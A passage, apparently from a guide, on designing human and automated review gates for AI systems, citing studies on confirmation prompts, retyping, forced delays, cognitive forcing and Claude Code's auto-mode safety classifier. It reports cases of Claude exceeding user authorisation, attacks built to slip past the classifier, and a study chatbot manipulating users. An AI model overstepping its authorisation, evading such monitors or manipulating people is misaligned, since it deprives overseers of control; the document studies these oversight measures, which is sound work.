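Every error they did count was one a clinician reversed, which points to a second alternative, undo. Undo lowers *L*, since a mistake reversed in time does little harm. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their participants press a key to change their previous answer. Those participants missed 10% of the rarest targets, compared with 31% for the rest. Many had apparently seen the target just as they pressed "absent". In later experiments, however, people still missed rare targets more often, even when they could correct themselves. Undo probably works better for slips than for errors the person never notices.

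It also needs a period in which the action has no lasting effect. The insurer could hold approved payments until the evening and let the reviewer recall any of them, but it can't recall a refusal letter once the customer has read it.

A sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps software from damaging anything outside it, lowers *L* in a different way. If a coding agent deletes every file in a disposable copy of a project, the programmer loses only the copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The agent's work eventually has to leave the sandbox, and a gate may be justified at that point.

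### Review one plan instead of fifty steps

When an agent's steps all serve one purpose, a person can review the plan before the agent starts. Reading a plan takes longer than reading one command, but the reviewer only has to do it once. The plan also shows her the reason for each command. A command to delete a folder may look routine until she sees that the plan was to rename the folder.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which seems to make plans a better place for a gate. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, and says that they scrutinise plans more often. Its experiment with testers supports the claim about reflexive clicking, but the rates alone don't establish either claim.

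In the insurer's case, a perfect reviewer would reject the eight wrong recommendations and approve the other 192 of the 200, or 96%. A reviewer who rejected eight correct recommendations and approved all eight wrong ones would also approve 96%. Anthropic says that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so even careful users should approve nearly all of them. We can't distinguish careful users from careless ones without knowing which prompts they should have rejected.

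A high rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. People reject plans because they have changed their minds, left something out of the request or prefer another approach, and plans are easy to reject because no work has been done on them yet. Such rejections don't show that people would notice a dangerous step in the middle of a plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault in that particular work.

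Plan review can also fail because the agent may depart from the plan. Approval to "tidy up the old branches" shouldn't cover deleting branches that colleagues are still using. The software needs to compare each action with what the person approved and ask her about any action that falls outside it.

### Let software check first

Claude Code's auto mode attempts that comparison. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later through version control, which records changes to the code. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A fast first stage leans toward blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the actions the first one flagged.

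Adding the second stage reduces false alarms but misses more dangers, a trade-off much like the one between *h* and *f* for a human reviewer. In tests of an early version, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower.

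In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's recorded history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

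The strengthened classifier misses 7% of Apollo Research's attacks, down from 12%. Apollo designed those attacks to get past the classifier, and ordinary work should contain few like them.

When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job instead of asking the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By then something has probably gone wrong, so the user faces few decisions, with a high *p*, as the insurer's reviewer does after the filter.

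A general-purpose AI model may be a less dependable checker if it can choose how much to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model reviewed financial summaries drafted by another AI and could look up each figure in the company's accounts. Almost every review checked either everything or nothing, switching between the two near the point where the costs stated in the prompt broke even. The model corrected the figure in all 20 cases where a lookup exposed an error, so its weakness was in deciding whether to look. An insurer that used such a model should require it to compare every claim with the policy.

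Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, describes two users who make exceptions to auto mode, both involving actions that are hard to take back. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode for work on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

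The rule supports the advice about production only if the gate catches enough errors. Suppose that after the automated check one production change in 1,000 is still wrong, that a wrong change costs $100,000, and that *c*, *f* and *W* are the same as at the insurer. If people at the gate catch 60% of the wrong changes, it saves $60 per change and costs about $20. If they click through and catch 14%, it saves $14, which is less than it costs. At one error in 1,000, the low-prevalence effect makes the second outcome more likely, so a bare approval button is a poor choice for the highest-stakes decisions.

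## Know what waits, tick boxes and retyping can achieve

Designers who want a stronger check than an approval button often add a countdown, a tick box, text to scroll through, or a field where the person types "DELETE" or the name of the item being deleted. The person does the same task whatever the case contains, so these steps are easy to build and can go in front of any decision, but they catch only a narrow range of errors.

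Most of the errors that waits, tick boxes and retyping can catch are slips. A slip is an action the person didn't intend, such as deleting the wrong folder because two have similar names. In an error of judgement, the person does what they intended but the intention was wrong, as when they delete a folder because they mistakenly believe nobody needs it. A designer can estimate what a step can catch by working out what a person has to notice to get through it the easiest way.

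| Step | What the easiest way through makes a person notice | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Nothing, since they can look away until it ends | A click they regret within seconds |
| Tick box | Where the box is | Hardly any |
| Scrolling to the end | Where the text ends | Hardly any |
| Typing "DELETE" | That the action is a deletion | Choosing the wrong command |
| Copying a name from the prompt | The letters of the name | The wrong target, if the name strikes them as wrong |
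| Entering a name without seeing it | Which target they want | The wrong target, because software can compare the two names |

The Citigroup trader could have scrolled through all 711 warnings in a few seconds without reading any. Typing "DELETE" takes more effort, but the word is the same for an empty folder and a customer database, and people who type it every day can soon do so as automatically as they click.

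### A trial of clicking and retyping

The best evidence on retyping comes from hospitals' attempts to prevent wrong-patient orders, which are often slips by doctors who know which patient they mean to treat. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study that attributed most of these errors to interruptions, when clinicians switched records and sometimes stayed in the wrong one. Many clinicians also don't check the name before ordering. In an eye-tracking simulation, physicians looked at the patient's identifying information only 62% of the time, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Varying rates of patient identity verification when using computerized provider order entry* (2020).

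Jason Adelman, a patient-safety doctor, recalls in the Joint Commission's *One catastrophic error led to a career* (2023) that his team developed two alerts against wrong-patient orders and then asked how they would know whether the alerts worked. Electronic records could not detect errors, so the team wrote a query to find orders that clinicians cancel and soon place again for another patient. The photograph studies later used this measure, called retract-and-reorder.

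In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) first tested the query by telephoning clinicians soon after it flagged an order. They confirmed that 170 of 223 flagged events (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They then used the query to estimate that clinicians in four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders and adds that voluntary reports had suggested about nine such errors a year in an average hospital.

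They then randomly assigned clinicians to three groups. One group ordered as usual. Clinicians in the second saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to verify the patient's identity. Clinicians in the third had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age to unlock the order screen. The trial ran from December 2010 to June 2011 and covered 901,776 ordering sessions by 4,028 clinicians.

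The single click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2 to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 41% (29 to 50%). The intervals don't overlap, so the advantage of re-entry is unlikely to be due to chance. Re-entry took clinicians 6.6 seconds.

A 16% reduction is more than one might expect from an alert that clinicians can dismiss by reflex. Some of them probably noticed the patient's name in the alert before clicking, when they might not otherwise have looked at it. A later trial by the same group supports this explanation. Its protocol, *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Effectiveness of Displaying Patient Photographs* (Adelman, 2024), describes a randomised design, which the earlier photograph studies lacked. AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* reports that clinicians saw no photograph,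 a photograph in the record's banner, a pop-up with a photograph and a button to click, or both the banner and the pop-up. All three displays reduced wrong-patient orders. The banner did about as well as the pop-up, and adding the pop-up to the banner brought no significant further reduction.

So a click adds little once the display is good. Retyping might still add something to a photograph, but neither trial compared them. US guidance has moved towards photographs anyway. According to Columbia University, an earlier edition of the national guide on patient identification recommended entering a patient's initials before signing an order. In the updated edition, Weatherford and colleagues, who include Adelman, strongly recommend photographs, and they do not mention retyping in their summary of its recommendations. They also dropped the advice to limit clinicians to one open record. *Effect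 of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) had found that this limit made no significant difference.

### Retyping in one emergency department

A Bronx emergency department tried a similar step. Before placing an order, clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth, and a wrong entry set off a second alert. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports 35% fewer near misses during the eight-week project, again counted by retract-and-reorder.

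This is much weaker evidence than the randomised trial. The hospital compared the weeks after the change with a period before it, and other software changes went live at the same time, according to a presentation of the project to HIMSS, a health technology association. The department also recorded only about four near misses a week with the alert in place, so a few more or fewer would have changed the percentage noticeably.

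*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that staff noticed they had the wrong patient before they typed anything. If that was typical, the retyping field helped mainly by making people look, and the software's check of their answer mattered less. Clinicians' time on the step also fell from 6.2 seconds to 4.0. Practice could explain that without any loss of attention, but a designer should check whether the step also catches a smaller share of errors as people get faster.

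### What the measure leaves out

The figures from the trial and the Bronx project, like those from the photograph studies, leave out errors that nobody noticed, which presumably include the orders that do the most harm. A hospital can therefore use the 41% reduction to estimate the overall effect on errors only if unnoticed errors fell by a similar proportion.

Re-entering the patient's details before placing an order can still remind a clinician who has opened the wrong record by accident which patient she meant to treat, whether or not she would have noticed the mistake later. But people who correct an order within ten minutes may also be those most likely to respond to a prompt. A clinician who has confused two patients in her mind will confidently enter the wrong patient's details.

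The true effect could be larger than 41% because the measure includes false alarms. In the validation, about 24% of flagged events were not wrong-patient orders, and checking a patient's identity would not prevent those. If false alarms made up the same share of events in the trial's control group and re-entry left them unchanged, a 41% fall in flagged events would mean a fall of about 54% in real errors.

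Designers in other fields can borrow the method, since many systems record what people undo. An insurer could count payments that a reviewer recalls and then sends to another customer. The time limits need checking for each use, and *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to set and validate them.

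### A wait gives people time they may not use

In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015), Green, Hripcsak and colleagues studied a forced delay in five New York emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, a dialog asked the clinician to confirm the patient's identity and blocked any response for the first 2.5 seconds.

Wrong-patient orders immediately fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later, the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the dialog. Green and colleagues didn't randomise, but they still found the immediate reduction when they used hospital inpatients as a comparison group, so a general improvement in ordering is unlikely to explain it.

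It is unclear how much of the reduction came from the 2.5-second wait, because no group saw the same dialog without it. The 30% reduction is nearly twice what Adelman and colleagues found for a single click, but the wait may not explain the difference. The two studies used different designs in different hospitals, and wrong-patient orders were more than three times as common in Green's emergency departments as in Adelman's four hospitals.

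Clinicians spent an average of 4.2 seconds on the dialog, 1.7 seconds more than the minimum. They averaged 4.9 seconds when they reported having the wrong patient and 4.1 seconds otherwise, so at least some of them were reading. But a clinician who ignored the dialog would have had to wait just as long for the delay to end. A longer wait, whether a flat 30 seconds or one matched to the length of the text, also gives people time without making them use it. Becker and colleagues list a forced delay among the remedies that failed to help people find rare targets.

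Even a wait this short adds up when it comes before every order. The dialog added only about two minutes to a shift, but Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours of physician time, or nearly 1,300 dialogs at 4.2 seconds each. Many of the errors were also minor. According to The Hospitalist, 21% of the retracted orders were for medications, 41% were for diagnostic procedures, and the rest were nursing and miscellaneous orders. If the dialog prevented every kind equally well, preventing one wrong medication order took about seven hours. Since the measure counts errors that clinicians corrected themselves, the hospital has to justify most of this time by the unnoticed errors the dialog also prevented, and nobody knows how many there were.

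### Making people act on the words that matter

A wait may work better if it directs people to what they need to read. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested this with people recruited online to review browser games. One game appeared to need a Microsoft plugin, and the site displayed what looked like a Windows dialog asking for permission to install it. Some participants saw the publisher named as Microsoft, while others saw "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros for the letter o.

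The dialog was shown to 2,277 people, each of whom saw one of twelve versions. In several versions, moving the mouse to the install button started another step, and the button didn't work until that step ended. The table shows four versions. Its last column gives the share of people who installed the fake publisher's software and later couldn't pick the publisher's name from a list.

| Version of the dialog | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from the fake publisher without knowing its name |
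|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% | 51% |
| Pop-up asking them to look at the publisher, with an "OK" button | 55% | 68% | 46% |
| Moving highlight on the publisher's name, and a five-second wait | 31% | 60% | 15% |
| Retyping the publisher's name, with pasting disabled | 32% | 60% | 8% |

People who saw the ordinary dialog were almost as likely to install from the fake publisher as from Microsoft, so what the dialog said barely affected their answers. The pop-up with "OK", which is close to a tick box reading "I have checked the publisher", helped only a little. The highlighted wait and the retyping both did significantly better than the ordinary dialog and hardly reduced installations from Microsoft.

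The retyping group also shows where the technique stops working. Of the 96 people in it who saw the fake name, 31 typed it out and installed the software anyway. Eight of them couldn't identify the name afterwards. The other 23 could, so retyping had made them read it, but they drew the wrong conclusion and went ahead. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

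In a second experiment, 573 people saw a dialog requesting access to their computer. Some saw a harmless request, to store a website cookie, and others saw a dangerous one, for access to every file and folder. Doubling the highlighted wait from five seconds to ten reduced approvals of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, but it also reduced approvals of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. The extra five seconds seem to have made people give up, whatever the request said. With retyping, only 7% approved the dangerous request, but approvals of the harmless one were also low, at 23% compared with 57% in the ordinary dialog. Most of these groups had fewer than 40 people, so the percentages are rough.

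In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues trained people to ignore the text. Participants spent two and a half minutes dismissing the same dialog as often as they could, while one field in it showed a useless count of the dialogs so far. Then the field changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The first time the instruction appeared, 14% of people followed it with the ordinary dialog and 15% with high-contrast lettering. The figure was 59% for the highlighted wait, 58% for a version in which people had to sweep the mouse across the text, and 73% for retyping.

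Those results came after heavy repetition, so they couldn't show how much attention each design had lost. The same team, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups with little repetition in a follow-up the next year, *Harder to Ignore*. Without any aid, repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Some of the designs that delayed people also lost effect, but the two that made people interact with the text itself did not.

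This is good evidence that acting on a text keeps people reading it when a highlight or a pause might not. But the task was artificial and lasted only a few minutes, so it is weak evidence of how a reviewer would behave in their third year on the job. The hidden message also gave participants the right answer, whereas a reviewer who reads a plumber's report still has to work out whether to refuse the claim.

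### Retype the thing that may be wrong

In the hospital trial, clinicians entered details of the patient, and the error to catch was selecting the wrong patient. Retyping is much less useful when the error is in something people don't retype. If the insurer made its reviewer retype the claim number, she would notice that she had opened the wrong file, but retyping would not help her catch a wrong decision on the right file.

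The source of the typed text matters too. A commenter on Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* described a system that made people type a job's name before deleting it. In three years there had been one accident, when someone who meant to delete a secondary job deleted the primary one. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but this mistake is easy to imagine if people can copy the name from the screen. A safer design hides the name, asks which job the person wants to delete, and compares the answer with the job they selected.

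That would work well for some of the insurer's errors. Suppose the AI system reads a repair bill of $5,800 as $58,000. If the reviewer has to enter the total from the bill before she sees the recommended payment, the software can catch the difference even if she doesn't. Clinicians needed 6.6 seconds for each re-entry. At that rate, all 200 claims would take her 22 minutes a day.

The slow leak is harder to catch. If the insurer made her retype the words "slow leak" from the plumber's report, she would probably read them, but she would still have to connect them with the exclusion in the policy. In the plugin experiment, 23 people read an obviously suspicious name without drawing the conclusion. The software would also have to choose the right words from the report. If it could do that reliably for every claim, it could probably compare them with the policy too.

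Reviewing an AI system's proposals also differs from ordering a drug in what the person knows beforehand. A doctor usually knows which patient she means to treat before she opens the order screen, so she can notice if the initials on it are someone else's. When a coding agent proposes to delete a database called "orders-eu-2", the programmer may have had no particular database in mind, so he can copy the name perfectly without having anything to compare it with. Retyping can help him only if he knows, from somewhere other than the agent's request, which database should be deleted.

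## Make the reviewer's own judgement open the gate

In several designs, the reviewer does some reasoning of her own before the decision takes effect, so she has something to compare with the AI's answer.

| Design | What the reviewer has to do | How to get through without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Decide the case before the AI's answer appears | Enter anything, then switch to the AI's answer |
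| Advice on request | Press a button to see the AI's answer | Press it at once and copy what appears |
| Name an assumption | Say what the AI took for granted | Pick any option from the list |
| Complete a partial explanation | Work out the part that the AI left out | Skip the gap and accept the answer |
| Give a reason | Write down why the answer is right or wrong | Type a stock phrase, or have a machine write one |

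A reviewer can cheat all five, so none of them automatically meets condition (b) of the two-part test. How well they work depends on how much time cheating saves and how many reviewers cheat.

### Holding back the AI's answer

Buçinca and colleagues showed pictures of meals to 199 people recruited online. For each meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, and 75% of the time it picked the right ingredient to remove. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested removing the one with the second most. Anyone who compared the suggestion with the picture had a chance of noticing the error.

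Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement saved and how similar its flavour was. Three forcing designs withheld the suggestion at first. In the first, participants answered alone and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In the second, they had to press a button to see it. In the third, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. Other participants had no AI.

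| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. The 48% probably overstates overreliance a little, since some people would have picked the runner-up without help. The results were also weaker for the full decision, which included choosing the replacement. When the AI was wrong, participants got both parts right 9% of the time with forcing and 3% with explanations. They followed the AI's wrong answer 26% of the time with forcing and 30% with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

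The last row of the table is harder to explain. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and forcing raised accuracy on those by 19 percentage points. That should have raised the overall score by almost five points, but it rose by only one. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. That gap may be due to chance, but it makes sense that people who think for themselves sometimes reject good advice.

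If those rates held elsewhere, forcing would produce more right answers only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. The insurer's break-even point would be lower, at about 5% before counting the reviewer's time, because a missed error costs it $1,000 and a false rejection only $200. Errors make up 4% of all its claims and 30% of those its filter picks out, so it should use forcing only on the claims the filter picks out. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest saving the most effective designs for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

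People sometimes decide before seeing an AI's recommendation even if nobody tells them to. In an experiment on urgent medical decisions reported in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), the recommendation appeared only at the end of each case description. Participants had often made an initial decision by then, so the recommendation served as a check on it. But decisions did not differ significantly between people who saw only an AI summary of the patient's information and those who also saw a recommendation. An early opinion may not be enough if the person has no reason to reconsider it.

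Answering first also takes time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) studied when people should get access to a language model during a critical-thinking task. According to the summary in *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), early access helped people who were short of time and could hurt those who had enough. An insurer that made its reviewer answer first on all 200 claims might leave the reviewer short of time and get worse decisions.

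### Why one click did as well as a 30-second wait

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. This is puzzling because pressing "See AI's suggestion" takes no more thought than pressing "OK", and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

The likely explanation is that participants in the meal study clicked to ask for help, not to approve an answer. They saw a picture of a meal and a question before they saw any suggestion, so they would naturally look at the meal first. People who already had an answer could enter it without seeing the AI's suggestion, so a wrong suggestion couldn't mislead them. People who asked for help could compare the suggestion with what they had already noticed. A reviewer who presses "approve", by contrast, has already seen the AI's answer, and her click ends the review.

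Order also matters for a wait. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form a guess during the 30-second wait and then check whether the AI's explanation supported it. A countdown on an approval button comes too late for this because the recommendation is already on the screen.

This doesn't show that the click and the wait work equally well, because fewer than 50 people on average used each design, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The click would probably also work less well at the insurer. Participants in the meal study had only 26 questions to answer, and the best performer in each batch earned a bonus. A reviewer with 200 claims to finish would soon learn to press the button as each claim opened, and would then always see the AI's answer before forming her own.

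### Letting the person's own work open the gate

A timer can't detect whether anyone is thinking. Su and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a design called Engage-to-Unlock. Software checks what the person has written and unlocks a feature once the work has reached a certain point. The design controls access to an AI tool rather than approval of the tool's output, but a deliberation gate could use the same method.

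The analysis covered 398 people, who each wrote an essay of at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. In the Engage-to-Unlock group, an AI assistant offered guidance from the start, but a second mode, which would write text for the user, stayed locked until an AI classifier found a position and at least one supporting argument in the draft. A dial showed writers their progress. Of the 107 people in this group, 98 unlocked the writing mode.

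To separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the delay, the researchers added a time-matched group. Each person in it had the same guidance but was due to get the writing mode when someone in the first group had unlocked it, whatever was in their own draft. Sixty people got it before they submitted their essays. Of these, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting argument, including 16 who had written nothing. Most of the sixty had not done the thinking, even though the delay had been long enough for someone in the first group to do it.

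After the essay, everyone worked without AI help to judge eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

| | Writing mode from the start | Unlocked by the draft | Unlocked by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
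| Prompts sent to the AI | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Flawed passages spotted and correctly diagnosed | 38% | 44% | 45% |

Delay alone matched Engage-to-Unlock on writing time, reported effort, text copied from the AI and flaws diagnosed. But the Engage-to-Unlock group, whose own drafts opened the gate, sent more prompts and judged the passages faster with no significant loss of accuracy.

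The last row matters most for designing a review gate. Neither delay nor Engage-to-Unlock significantly increased the share of flaws that people diagnosed, even compared with having the writing mode from the start. Overall accuracy on the passages was 62% to 66% in every group, including one that wrote without AI. Engage-to-Unlock changed how people worked, but there is no good evidence that it made them better at catching errors.

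The comparison with the clock is also weakened by unequal access to the writing mode. In the time-matched group, 36% of people wrote without it, compared with 8% of the Engage-to-Unlock group. Of the 94 people in the time-matched group, 14 never got the unlock they were due because a software fault stopped the timer after 20 minutes, 12 submitted their essays before their unlock time, and eight were paired with someone who had never unlocked the mode. People without the writing mode couldn't copy from it, so the unequal access probably made delay look better on the share of copied text.

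The other weakness is that Su and colleagues recruited the time-matched group separately, after the rest of the experiment. They randomly assigned people only to the other groups, so the differences in prompts and judging time between the two unlock groups could be due to differences between the people in them.

### Asking what a plan takes for granted

A reviewer can't always answer before seeing the AI's answer. A programmer would have to do a good part of a coding agent's work to write her own plan for it. She can still ask what the agent's plan assumes. For instance, a plan to delete old branches may assume that no colleague is using them.

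Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions of this kind on 214 people, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted a wrong step in one plan, left an essential step out of another and added irrelevant steps to a third. The drafts repeated these errors.

Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. What happened next depended on their group:

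- One group clicked "Proceed".
- One group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed in including it, either by picking from a list or in their own words.
- One group named the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed.
- One group answered both the assumptions question and the what-if question.

Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for the planted error.

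Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered it had the lowest rate, but the difference was significant only when compared with the what-if question, not with the "Proceed" button. Asking both questions brought no significant improvement either. Participants still found the what-if question more helpful, so asking users which gate they like is a poor way to choose one.

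A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks seems to contradict the main result. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of giving accurate feedback. This may be a labelling mistake. The adjusted ranking of the four groups is the exact reverse of the unadjusted one, yet the paper calls the two consistent. The adjusted model also shows higher accuracy on tasks that contained errors, although the raw scores were lower on them. Both reversals would make sense if the model had counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. In that case, the adjusted analysis would be good evidence that the assumptions question works better than a "Proceed" button alone. Until someone checks the data, the experiment supports little more than preferring the assumptions question to the what-if question.

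That difference may arise because people have to compare a plan with the task to find its assumptions, whereas they can say what would happen if a step failed without asking whether the step should be there. The assumptions question may also have helped by supplying information. An AI model had written the listed options, so a participant could read an assumption she wouldn't have thought of herself.

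The question had no right or wrong answers, so people could pick an option at random. They also had to examine only one step, which might not be the faulty one, and they couldn't examine a step that was missing. A gate for a coding agent could improve on this by choosing the step for the reviewer, such as the first one that can't be undone, and asking what would have to be true for that step to be safe.

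### Partial explanations and written reasons

A partial explanation leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that the person has to supply it. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report that people who saw partial solutions relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but complete solutions worked even better.

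The maze experiments suggest why. If the AI had drawn only half of a wrong route, people might not have seen where it crossed a wall. So a designer who wants to leave something out should keep the evidence and remove the conclusion. The insurer could show the reviewer the plumber's finding and the relevant exclusion, and let them work out whether the claim is covered.

Another option is to phrase the AI's explanation as a question. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) in which people judged the logic of arguments more accurately when an AI system did this than when it stated the explanation outright.

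Asking for a written reply has less support. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at set points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Some of them had a separate program that warned them when it detected manipulation in the conversation. People without the program followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A plain warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When the same warning also required a written reply, people followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other two rates.

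With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show whether the reply did harm, did nothing or helped a little. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants faced no consequences for choosing the worse hotel. But the result resembles that of the warfarin trial, in which an alert that required a response did no better than a passive one. Once a warning has named the problem, people have the useful information, and requiring a reply may only make them want to dismiss the warning.

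A reason is more useful if the reviewer gives it before she decides and it points to something specific. "Reviewed and appropriate" could apply to any claim. If she has to mark the sentence in the plumber's report that gives the cause of the damage, she has to find it, and a colleague can quickly check whether she marked the right one.

### Where forcing helps less

The most discouraging result comes from psychiatry, in *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026). As Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe the study, 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence with recommendations from an AI, and none of three forcing designs reduced the bias that the recommendations introduced.

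The results may differ from the meal study's because the errors were of a different kind. People could see the AI's mistakes about meals because the ingredient it had overlooked was in the picture. Bias is a pattern across many cases, such as rating one group of patients as more dangerous than another with the same symptoms. A person looking at a single case may find nothing wrong, however hard she thinks. Thinking for herself also won't help much if she shares the bias.

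Replacing an AI's instructions with flags did help in an earlier experiment. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical help and the police for people in a mental health crisis. Some received an instruction from a biased AI, such as to call the police. Others saw only a flag when the AI predicted a risk of violence. MIT News reports that the instructions strongly influenced people, whereas the flags let them keep to their own unbiased decisions. A flag leaves the decision to the person, much like a partial explanation without its conclusion. But flags helped here because people's decisions were unbiased to begin with.

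Forcing may also help people less if they have a low "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait with four questions and split their participants into a high half and a low half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got the whole decision right from 2% to 11% in the high half. In the low half, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. Vejandla and colleagues' null result was also most pronounced among people with a low need for cognition.

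The gap in the meal study between people with a high and a low need for cognition is less clear than those figures suggest. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, forcing helped both halves by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half. Buçinca and colleagues also tested the halves separately, and a significant result in only one half doesn't show that the halves differ. The high half, who gained most from forcing, trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the plain explanations, while the low half rated the two about the same.

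Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might suit people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. But an employer could hardly use a personality test to decide who gets a stricter gate, and reviewers would have good reason to object. Making the thinking easier for everyone by putting the evidence next to the rule it bears on, and then checking whether particular reviewers still miss errors, would be more practical.

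### Make accepting and rejecting cost the same

At most gates, one answer takes more work than the other. Suppose the insurer's reviewer has to do three extra minutes of paperwork for each rejection. She will reject a claim when she is sure, but a mild doubt may not seem worth the extra work, even though a deliberation gate is supposed to produce such doubts. She can think the claim through as the gate requires and still approve it to save time.

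Making approval harder than rejection has the opposite fault. If the insurer required a form for every approval and none for rejections, a tired reviewer would reject more. Her catch rate would rise and the gate would seem to work, but she would be rejecting to avoid the form, not because she had found errors. Fourteen of the 20 claims the filter picks have correct recommendations, so each extra ten percentage points of false rejections would cost the insurer $280 a day.

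The simplest way to equalise the effort is to ask for the reasoning before the verdict. Ghosh and colleagues made participants answer questions first, whether they went on to accept the plan or criticise it. In the meal study, too, people made the same two choices from lists whether they followed the AI or ignored it. With the warfarin alert, by contrast, only clinicians who overrode it had to give a reason. None of these experiments varied only the balance of effort, so the argument for equal effort rests mainly on the cost-benefit account of why people overrely.

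If a bad change to a live service costs $100,000 and a delayed good one costs $200, an organisation can raise the standard for approval, for instance by telling reviewers to approve a change only if they have seen a tested way to reverse it. It can also require a second reviewer for the most expensive changes. Making approval tedious works less well because it puts reviewers off good changes as much as bad ones.

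Reviewers also need a third answer for cases they can't decide, and it should take as much effort as the other two. If "refer to a specialist" is the only button that skips the questions, reviewers will use it to avoid them, and specialists will soon have more cases than they can handle.

### Answer first at the insurer

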